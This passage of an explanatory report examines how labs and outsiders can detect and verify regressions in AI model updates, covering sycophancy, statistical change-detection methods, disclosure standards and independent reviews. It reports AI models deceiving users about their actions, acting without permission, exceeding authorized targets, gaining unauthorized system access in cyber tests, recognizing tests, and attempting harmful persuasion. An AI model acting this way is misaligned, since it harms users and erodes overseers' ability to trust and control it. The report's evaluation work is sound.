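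OpenAI kept the first promise at least in part, since the GPT-5 system card included sycophancy scores, although the warmer version that followed came without one. It is unclear whether the alpha phase ever took place. Sycophancy outlasted the April update. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was still working to make ChatGPT less inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear.

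The best evidence on blocking launches came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, Pearl (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less lazy but did not always tell users truthfully what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model had scored worse than its predecessor on two evaluations covering these behaviors.

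In May 2025 OpenAI was using deception tests mainly to track progress, so cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a real change. But Astra was a major model that could act on users' behalf, so its cancellation doesn't show that a small personality change would face the same scrutiny. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of the decision but argued that no company should make such decisions alone, because each has strong financial reasons to release its best model.

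OpenAI has also built new tests in response to its failures. *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement for the previous model, described one based on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they went beyond their authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

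Yet Jackson reported that in other simulations, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute noted that the model often seemed aware it was in a simulation. The two sets of tests differ, so both results may be correct. A company can fix the failure its new test was designed to catch while related behavior gets worse.

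In September 2025, Anthropic promised to run the more sensitive evaluations it had developed continuously on the live service and to build better tools for investigating complaints. It had already added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate token-selection method with an exact but slightly less efficient one.

The following spring, Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API and the software that runs its models were unaffected, which suggests its monitoring of that software had improved. But this time the faults were in Claude Code. Anthropic again found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first.

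In April 2026 Anthropic therefore promised tighter control over the product as well:

- More of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.
- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with ablations to check individual lines.
- Any change that might make Claude less capable in exchange for some other benefit would have a soak period, broader tests and a gradual rollout.

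Anthropic also reset usage limits for all subscribers that day. These measures closely match the faults, especially the first, because staff had often been using a different version from customers. It is unclear whether Anthropic has applied the new rules to every change since.

### Can fast rollback replace testing?

BoundaryML (2025) advised developers who build on AI models to "rollback immediately, investigate later", which is sensible once a problem has appeared. It also wanted them to test on the full range of what their users do. A company might decide to test less and reverse bad updates faster, since real use exposed problems that extensive testing had missed, but relying on rollback in place of testing goes further than BoundaryML's advice.

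More offline tests of the kind OpenAI already had would not have caught the GPT-4o problem, and heavy testing delays good updates as well as bad ones. OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it find subtle changes in tone or style.

But in these cases, most of the delay came before the companies knew what to reverse. OpenAI took about three days to recognize the GPT-4o problem and one more to complete the rollback. Anthropic's routing bug had been live for weeks before the company understood it. Rolling back immediately is also difficult when several changes overlap, because the company may not know which one to undo.

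Rollback also depends on someone noticing the problem, and people are less likely to complain about an answer that pleases them. The GPT-4o update was so flattering that people noticed within days. A milder version might have stayed in use for months, especially if the company relied on the same ratings that had made the update look good.

Meanwhile, an update that raises sycophancy by one point would produce nearly 3 million extra sycophantic answers in four days, based on the earlier estimate of five million a week. A programmer can usually rewrite bad code, but rolling back the model doesn't help someone who has already quit a job because a chatbot praised the idea. If the company had first released the update to 1% of users for those four days, it would have produced about 29,000 extra sycophantic answers.

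Rollback therefore works best alongside a staged release, for faults that users notice quickly and can easily recover from. Before release, companies need to test for harms that are hard to notice or undo. The ability to reverse an update supports a company's promise to fix whatever goes wrong, but it is not evidence for an announcement on release day that nothing has got worse.

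## What outsiders can measure without the lab's help

Users noticed most of the Claude faults first, but complaints alone are weak evidence. Outsiders who want stronger evidence have to show both that the model changed and that it got worse. They can now detect changes in many models for a few dollars a year or less. Showing that a change made the model worse takes much more work, and most published attempts have results that several explanations could fit.

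### Tracking the probabilities of the next word

Before it writes each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token it could write. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities, along with the text. Log probabilities can reveal a change too small to show in the text. If an update lowers the probability that a reply begins with "Hello" from 62% to 60%, most replies will still begin with "Hello", but the log probability will fall.

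Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these numbers to monitor models in five steps:

1. Send the letter "x" as the prompt and ask for one token in reply, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat the request to build up one set of responses from before a possible change and another from after it. One response from each isn't enough, because the numbers vary slightly depending on which other requests the server is handling.
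3. Average each token's log probability within each set.
4. Calculate the gap between the sets, S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i before and after, and m is the number of tokens.
5. Pool the responses, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate S, many times over. If few random splits give a gap as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

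The prompt doesn't need to be related to the change. Further training usually alters all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its answers to unrelated prompts too.

To test the log-probability method, Chauvin and colleagues altered each of five small open models in 58 ways, for example by training it on a few more conversations or deleting some of its weights. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect detection, the method scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for asking 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for comparing the text of longer replies. The margins of error for the top two overlap, but log probabilities were much better at revealing tiny changes, down to a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring with log probabilities would cost $0.14 a year, while the algebra questions would cost $332 and the text comparison $146.

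The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each of which is one model as served by one provider. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, which many companies can host because the weights are public. The companies that mainly host such models averaged about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure combined. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, but they were observed for a combined total of only 6.9 years, so by the rule of three their true rate could be as high as 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

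These counts may be too high or too low. The researchers flagged only very large jumps, so they probably missed smaller changes, and they had no official record to check the jumps against. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

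Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It searches for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied.

Suppose the model's internal scores for those two tokens differ by g, and no other token comes close. At temperature T, the probability that it writes the leading one is:

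p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

At a temperature (T) of 0.01, two tokens with equal top scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An update that moves the scores apart by just 0.05 raises the leader's chance to 99.3%, which a tester can detect in a few replies. If one token had started a full point ahead, the model would have chosen it practically every time before and after the update, and the tester would have seen no change. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but limited numerical precision and small variations on the server make them fairly easy to find.

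The researchers send many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get more than one answer. They record 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a baseline, then later collect three more replies to each and check whether the mix of answers has changed. A single prompt would give too many false alarms, because a prompt with two equally likely answers produces three identical replies a quarter of the time. If nothing has changed, all five prompts will each produce three identical replies only about once in 1,000 tests.

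At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost about $2.20 a year, roughly a thirtieth as much as the nearest alternative that also relies on text alone. In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, which had started sending requests for a Mistral model to a different model twice its size. The method fails if the provider hides the first words the model writes, as happened with two reasoning models on Amazon's service.

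### Fingerprints from a fixed set of prompts

A prompt that is nearly tied for one model usually isn't for another, so a tester may need to find new ones after every change. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid this by giving every endpoint the same prompts. Their system makes 800 short requests and converts each reply into a list of numbers, so that similar replies have similar lists. For each prompt it then calculates an energy distance:

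E = 2 × (average distance between old and new replies) − (average distance among old replies) − (average distance among new replies)

If the endpoint hasn't changed, old replies differ from new ones about as much as they differ from each other, and E is close to zero. The system adds up the distances for all the prompts and uses random splits, as before, to judge whether the total is larger than chance would produce. It also combines the evidence from successive fingerprints before it reports a change, because an hourly test at the 5% level would otherwise raise more than one false alarm a day.

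The researchers deliberately changed a model they ran themselves in five ways. The system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision on the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

Using the same prompts everywhere also lets outsiders compare providers. In November 2025, Kimi K2 was completely stable on the endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, while nearly every fingerprint of the same model at DeepInfra registered as a change. In December the system flagged a change at another host, Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

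### Why detecting a change doesn't show harm

These methods test whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. To call a change a regression, someone has to judge the new replies worse by some standard, and none of the methods applies one. They would flag an update that only corrected mistakes just as they would flag one that introduced them. Nobody showed that Parasail's new hardware made the answers worse, for example. One of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025 was probably superficial, because the tokens looked different but their probabilities stayed the same.

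A lack of alarms is also weak evidence that nothing has regressed. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a monitor that sent one request an hour would have reached a faulty server about once every five days. An API monitor would have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, since Anthropic found that the API was unaffected.

Change detection therefore helps most with unannounced changes. It can provide evidence against a provider's claim to be serving the same model as before, and developers can use it to decide when to rerun more expensive tests. It would have added little in August 2025, because OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 was changing.

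### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known attempt to show that a model got worse is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which gave the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same tasks. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as the Genetic Literacy Project reported.

Every number in that test was prime, so the right answer was always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and almost always guessed "composite" in June, so a test made up only of composites would have shown a huge improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all the versions were equally bad at the task and only their default guess had changed.

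Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test. On the expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 classified nearly 99% of the numbers as composite, so it scored about the same as if it had given that answer every time.

GPT-4's March score of 84% does not rule out the view that it had only been guessing, because the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 82% of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A program that checked only those three divisors and otherwise answered "prime" would score about 91% on the revised test. The March version could therefore have done well without being able to tell whether a number with no small factors is prime.

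The critique removes most of the evidence that GPT-4 had lost mathematical ability, but the model's behavior had still changed. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, which had raised accuracy in March from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June the model no longer followed that instruction, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. For a developer whose product relied on that prompt, this was a regression. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behavior can hurt users as much as a loss of ability.

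In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. OpenAI was more careful that July than in its later statement about sycophancy. It said most metrics had improved but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

Chen and colleagues could compare two versions directly because OpenAI offered both as snapshots. A later study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), had to rely on an alias. It examined how ChatGPT responds to people drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for four harmful behaviors, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and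 four helpful ones, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help.

The researchers adapted their method from SpiralBench and compared their API results from early October with SpiralBench's from mid-August. Both sets of results covered the same 14 opening prompts, with GPT-5 as the judge. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. By October that ratio had roughly reversed, although the API name was the same. ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, which makes it less likely that a difference in procedure caused the reversal.

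This was a large improvement, but it neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's claim of 15 August. That claim compared the warmer GPT-5 with the launch version. The researchers can't tell which versions they compared, because the name they used, gpt-5-chat-latest, pointed to whichever snapshot ChatGPT was using. The August run may have tested the launch version or the warmer one, and the October run may have tested the warmer one or its successor of 3 October. Even if the runs compared the launch version with the warmer one, the reversal is in the total for all the behaviors rather than in sycophancy alone.

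The tests also used the API, whereas most people use the app. To see whether that matters, research assistants ran half of the October study's conversations in ChatGPT, copying each message by hand. The table shows the human graders' average scores per turn. Graders rated each instance of a behavior from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several instances.

| Behavior | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
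|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, total | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Helpful, total | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. For GPT-5, all three differences between the API and the app are within the noise. That gives some reason to think API tests of its sycophancy carry over to the app, but 14 conversations per condition is a small sample. Sycophancy would have to rise from 0.78 to about 1.45 between two versions of GPT-5 in the app for a study of this size to detect the change 80% of the time, assuming the two versions' scores were equally noisy. The two human graders also agreed poorly about sycophancy, with a correlation of 0.21 between their scores.

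### Three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models will try to talk people into harmful beliefs or acts. It compared the March, May and June 2025 versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which outsiders could access by date, at least for a while. One AI model played the person Gemini was told to persuade, and another judged whether Gemini's first reply was an attempt to do so.

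On the most extreme topics, the May version of Gemini attempted persuasion very often. The June version's rate was about 50 percentage points lower on two subjects, physical violence and the sexual assault of minors. With about 20 topics per subject, a fall of that size means Gemini stopped trying on around ten topics in each. A 10-point fall would have involved only two topics, which could easily be chance.

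Kowal and colleagues had told Google about their results and credited their research with part of the improvement. That is plausible, but the comparison can't show why Gemini changed. Google replaced the available versions twice during the project and retired the old ones, so the team could compare all three only because it had saved the earlier results.

### Evidence from users' own logs

Heavy users of a model may have an unplanned baseline, because their software keeps logs. During the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The most detailed evidence came from one team's work on a compiler. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Stella Laurenzo posted this evidence on GitHub, with data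 analysis by Ben Vanik.

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (Vanik, posting as benvanik, 2026) drew on 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The files appeared to show Claude doing less research before changing code.

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
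| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These measures are useful because they describe what Claude did rather than how its user felt. But the baseline contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 in the last period. Files read per edit were also already falling during the baseline period, from 21.8 in the first week to 5.2 in the third. Vanik had lost most of his January logs, which might have shown what was normal.

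Vanik also expanded his work, from one to three sessions at a time in February to between five and ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. Unfamiliar projects and less supervision could change how often Claude read files or needed correcting. The analysis reports an 80-fold rise in requests, but its February count looks incomplete. It lists 1,498 requests for the whole month, whereas the figures on edits imply about 16,000 tool calls in the two-week baseline alone.

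One of the most striking results is close to meaningless. Vanik wrote a script to catch Claude making excuses or stopping early by searching for phrases such as "good stopping point". It found 173 cases after 8 March and none before. He had added each phrase in response to a particular incident, so the script was bound to find more cases in the period those incidents came from. Claude also wrote the report, and in a closing note it asks Anthropic to restore its ability to think.

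Vanik linked the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, posting as bcherny, replied that this affected only the display. He pointed instead to Opus 4.6, a new model that began setting its own reasoning length on 9 February, and to a lower default effort that Anthropic set in early March. The baseline therefore covers time both before and after the new model's launch.

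Anthropic later confirmed that faults in Claude Code had made it worse, so the users were right about the general problem. But the number of files read per edit fell by almost half in mid-February, before the earliest of the three changes Anthropic blamed. The new way of reasoning or the change in Vanik's work might explain that fall. We can't separate their effects using the logs, because Vanik never gave the old and new versions the same tasks.

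### Public trackers

A public tracker avoids that problem by setting the same kind of task every day. MarginLab runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives how much the pass rate must change before MarginLab calls a result significant. The last column of the table adds an estimate of how large a real drop must be for the tracker to detect it 80% of the time.

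| Period | Tasks | Change needed for significance | Real drop detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.8 points | 20 points |
| One week | 350 | 4.8 points | 7 points |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |

The tracker can reveal a collapse within a day or a moderate decline within weeks. It would probably have missed the 3% drop from Claude Code's word limits, because the drop lasted only long enough for about 200 tasks, and with that many, a change has to reach about 7 points to be significant. Daily results also produce false alarms. At the 5% level, the tracker would show about 18 significant changes a year even if the product never changed.

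MarginLab's calculation treats each task as an independent coin toss. If the tracker reuses the same tasks, a month of results measures performance on those tasks more precisely but adds little information about other kinds of work. Tasks that start in a new session also can't expose bugs that appear only in resumed sessions, such as Claude Code's deleted-reasoning bug.

MarginLab always uses the latest release of Claude Code with the best current model, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. This setup matches what users get, but if the score falls, the tracker can't show whether the model or the software around it caused the drop. Cost is another obstacle. DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues (2025).

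### What blocks an exact replication

To repeat OpenAI's August 2025 comparison, an outsider would first need both versions of GPT-5's personality. ChatGPT users could not choose the launch version after OpenAI replaced it, and the API alias changes with the app. Anyone without saved replies from the first eight days has no baseline, and saved replies help only if they answer prompts relevant to the comparison.

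The outsider would also need to know how OpenAI made the model warmer. If OpenAI trained the model further, the API alias may have received the change too. If it edited ChatGPT's system prompt, someone testing through the API would have to add the same text, which OpenAI did not publish with its announcement.

Testing in the app avoids that difficulty but introduces others. ChatGPT can use a person's past chats, and OpenAI has said that it may send sensitive conversations to a different model. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that this switching happens through the API. They used temporary chats to turn off memory, and their assistants had to copy 560 replies by hand. Ruling out a one-percentage-point rise from a 5% rate takes about 5,900 independent replies from each version, more than ten times the number they copied.

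OpenAI has not published the prompts or scoring rules for its sycophancy test. Outsiders can write their own test, but a different result might only mean that the two tests measure different things. Chen and colleagues released all their prompts and the models' answers, so Narayanan and Kapoor could discover that every number in the primality test was prime. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the test behind its August claim for a similar flaw.

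## What a lab would have to disclose for the claim to be checked

OpenAI could have made its August 2025 claim much easier to check by adding about 100 words and linking to some sample prompts. A company that has run a careful before-and-after test already has most of the missing details. The table lists ten of these details, each with an error that readers could miss without it.

| What to disclose | Error it exposes |
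|---|---|
| Exact identity of both versions, including system prompt, settings and harness | The company tested one configuration and users got another |
| Date of each test run | The company tested before making its last changes, or reused an old baseline score |
| Description of the test, with sample prompts and scoring rules | The test measures something else, as when every number in a test of primality was prime |
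| Number of prompts, and of replies to each | The test was too small, or the company counted repeated replies as independent |
| Scores for both versions, with an interval for the difference | The company mistook a noisy result for evidence of no change |
| The margin, and when the company fixed it | The company chose a margin that it knew the update would meet |
| The judge model, and its error rates on each version | The judge misses many bad replies, which makes a rise look smaller |
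| Results for important groups of users and prompts | A large rise in a small group disappears in the average |
| Every measure the company ran, including those that fell | The company reported only the tests that the update passed |
| Known limits | Readers assume that the test covered long conversations or resumed sessions |

The interval should describe the difference between the versions, because separate intervals for the two scores waste the advantage of using the same prompts. The simplest way to provide it is to publish two counts. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the new version gave a bad reply, and c the number on which only the old one did. With n independent prompts and one reply to each:

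Change = (b − c) / n

SE = √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n

Anyone can then calculate the upper bound and compare it with a margin of their own.

The date a lab set its margin is harder to verify, since the lab could backdate it. The lab could prevent suspicion by publishing its test plan before the test. If the plan has to stay private, the lab could publish a hash of it instead. Once the lab released the plan, readers could use the hash to check whether it had been edited.

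### The August claim, rewritten

OpenAI wrote that "Internal tests show no rise in sycophancy compared to the previous GPT-5 personality." A full disclosure might look like this, with every date, number and result invented:

> On 14 August we gave the old and new versions the same 6,000 prompts, using ChatGPT's default settings. Sycophancy rose from 5.0% to 5.2%. 126 replies got worse and 114 got better. With 95% confidence, the rise is below 0.63 points. Our limit, set on 1 August, was 1 point. Our judge model missed 20% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. On 600 prompts from distressed users, the rate rose by 1.5 points, and the true rise could be as high as 3.1 points. Of 12 other measures, five fell, none by more than 0.4 points. We did not test long conversations. The linked page gives version details, sample prompts and all results.

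With these details, readers could correct the measured change for the judge's errors. The judge misses a fifth of sycophantic replies, so the true change is probably larger than the measured one. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, readers can divide the upper bound by 0.79 (the 80% of sycophantic replies the judge catches minus the 1% of other replies it wrongly flags). This raises the bound to about 0.8 points, which is still within the limit. A clinic that serves distressed people would learn that the company hadn't ruled out a 3-point rise for them, and it could delay the update or run its own test.

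The company could still put a short sentence at the top. "We ruled out an overall rise of 1 point or more" would be accurate, unlike "No rise."

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

In 2025, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes and their known limitations. Six notices from the following year show that the level of detail still varies considerably at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

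| Notice | What changed | What the company reported about the effect | Did it report a decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI release note, January | GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt | The aim, a more conversational model | No |
| OpenAI release notes, January–February | GPT-5.2's thinking time | Users preferred faster responses | Yes, an accidental cut to Extended thinking |
| OpenAI developer changelog, February | Speed of two models | About 40% faster, with the same weights | No |
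| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card | A new model | A comparison with the previous model on nine kinds of disallowed content | In part: most falls were not statistically significant |
| Anthropic's Claude Code post, 23 April | Reasoning effort, handling of old reasoning, and word limits | Causes and dates, and a 3% drop on one evaluation | Yes |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement | A new model | Exceeded its authorized target in 0% of test runs, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Not on this test |

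Anthropic's post is the most informative about what changed, but it leaves out the details readers need to judge the 3% drop. Anthropic published it after weeks of complaints, when it had to explain a failure. The GPT-5.5 card is a better precedent in one respect, because OpenAI raised the possibility of regressions when it introduced the model, though only in terms of statistical significance.

Companies are much better at recording that a model changed than at letting outsiders check the effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, and all 13 earned the point for having a public change log. The change log is one of eight disclosures about releases, as is a protocol for versioning and retiring models. Companies averaged 69% on those eight, but only 32% on disclosures about risks and 37% on disclosures about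 safety measures built into the model.

No company published the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its tests of those safety measures. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned four of the five points in that group, missing only this one. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, either.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. That probably exaggerates the decline, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 criteria unchanged and made several others stricter. The drop in cooperation is easier to interpret, since 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

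### Connecting a result to the version users get

A full disclosure can still mislead if users can't tell whether they are getting the version that the company tested. In Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, this is a problem of reference. Suppose r(i, c) is the configuration that someone reaches by using the model name i in context c, where the context includes the time, the region and the user's account. The name is stable over a set of contexts C if:

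r(i, c) = s for every c in C

A test result applies to one fixed configuration, including the weights, system prompt, filters, settings and serving software. If a model's name doesn't always refer to the same configuration, a result may be correct for the system the lab tested but not be reliable evidence about the one a user has.

A security auditor of ordinary software can publish the hash of the exact file they examined, and anyone can check whether their own copy matches. People who use a hosted model can't do this check because they never receive the file.

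OpenAI's API has offered a partial substitute, a code called system_fingerprint that is meant to identify the configuration behind each reply. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes from six OpenAI model names by repeating one prompt from one account, with the temperature at zero and all other settings fixed. Even so, the four dated snapshots among them each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of a snapshot's replies.

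The study shows that a developer can't use the code to confirm that they have reached the configuration a company tested. It doesn't show that the snapshots' behavior changed, because the researchers analysed the codes, not the quality of the replies. OpenAI has not explained exactly what the code covers, and a new one might reflect a different server that gives the same answers. Small differences in serving may also matter, as Kübler and colleagues' tests on different hardware showed. OpenAI now marks the code as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API.

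A company could go further by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove which software it is running. The environment would sign each reply, and any change to the configuration would change the proof. This requires special hardware and the company's cooperation. Outsiders can detect changes without either by using black-box methods, but these give only statistical evidence, and a company that recognized the test prompts could tune a new version to pass.

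A lab could also provide cryptographic proofs. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and later prove that the model produced a particular reply. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. That is far too much computation for every reply, but proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the total. Outsiders would have to choose the replies at random after the provider had sent them, so that it couldn't use the committed model only when it expected a check.

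A proof of this kind can expose a substituted model, but it can't show that the model is good. It would not have revealed Claude Code's deleted-reasoning bug, in which the right model was working from an incomplete record.

### Three ways to let outsiders check

The easiest way to expose a badly designed test, such as the test of GPT-4 on prime numbers, is to publish it. But even with a published test, no one can repeat the comparison unless both versions of the model are still available, and the test covers only what the company chose to measure.

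If a company keeps the old version available, outsiders can run their own tests. A developer could run both versions on its customers' requests, and a researcher could test for a harm that the company hadn't considered. To reproduce a change in an app, the company would also have to keep the old system prompt and harness. Keeping old versions available costs money, and some shouldn't stay in public use. For example, after OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, it could reasonably have let only researchers use it.

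A side-by-side test can also hide a fault in the software that serves both versions. If a lab runs last month's model on this month's faulty software, both versions will do badly and the comparison may show no difference. Replies saved before the update would help reveal the problem.

The third way is to give an independent evaluator confidential access to the tests, the raw results and both versions of the model. This suits tests that would be dangerous to publish, such as those that check whether a model will help with weapons. The public then has to trust the evaluator, and the terms of access affect how far that trust is justified.

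### What private evidence changed in METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports on such terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, argued that catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was unlikely. It also listed four ways the argument might fail, including that models might recognize tests more often than the company believed. A lab claiming no regression could include a similar list of ways its claim might be wrong.

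In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based on the internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

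The conclusion that risk was low therefore still held after the private evidence was considered, but the evidence changed the assessment of how much the safeguards contributed to that low risk. Similarly, an evaluator checking a chatbot update might agree that sycophancy hadn't risen much but find that the judge model missed half the cases.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could not look for evidence the company had left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change after the company gave feedback. But a reviewer that has to accept a veto can't promise to publish bad news.

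METR had better access and terms for another review the following month. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Companies should allow at least that disclosure when an evaluator checks a no-regression claim.

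Preparing for an outside review can also expose mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

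No evaluator could give every small update this much attention, but one could inspect a lab's test suite once or twice a year and check a few updates chosen at random. The lab wouldn't know in advance which claims it would have to support.

### Would publishing tests ruin them?

If a company publishes its test prompts, they can end up in training data, and later models may learn to pass the test without behaving better elsewhere. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest splitting the prompts that outsiders use to identify a model into a public set, which anyone can use, and a private set, which the testers replace over time. If results change on the private set but not on the public one, the company may have adapted to the public prompts.

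The same division would work for a sycophancy test. The company could publish 200 sample prompts, keep several thousand private, and release the private ones when it retired them. Readers could then look for flaws in the test, though only after a delay.

Keeping test prompts private doesn't solve the whole problem. A lab that holds its own private prompts can still tune its model to them, and an outsider who sends private prompts through the API reveals them to the lab. A lab might also retire a test just as its scores begin to fall. To make that harder, it should run both the old and new tests on both model versions whenever it switches tests.

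### Would disclosure help attackers and competitors?

Most of the ten items are of little use to an attacker. Knowing that a test used 6,000 prompts, or that the margin was 1 point, doesn't help anyone break a safeguard. A competitor might learn more from a system prompt or a detailed description of the serving software, but the lab could publish a hash of each and show the originals to an evaluator.

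The security objection is stronger for results by subgroup. If a company announces that its new model is worse at resisting one type of jailbreak, it tells attackers where to start. The company could publish a combined score and give the evaluator the breakdown, or it could delay publication until it has fixed the weakness. Either choice leaves some users without information they need, such as a school that wants to know whether its students might try the affected prompts. Sycophancy results would help attackers much less, so security is a poor reason to withhold them.

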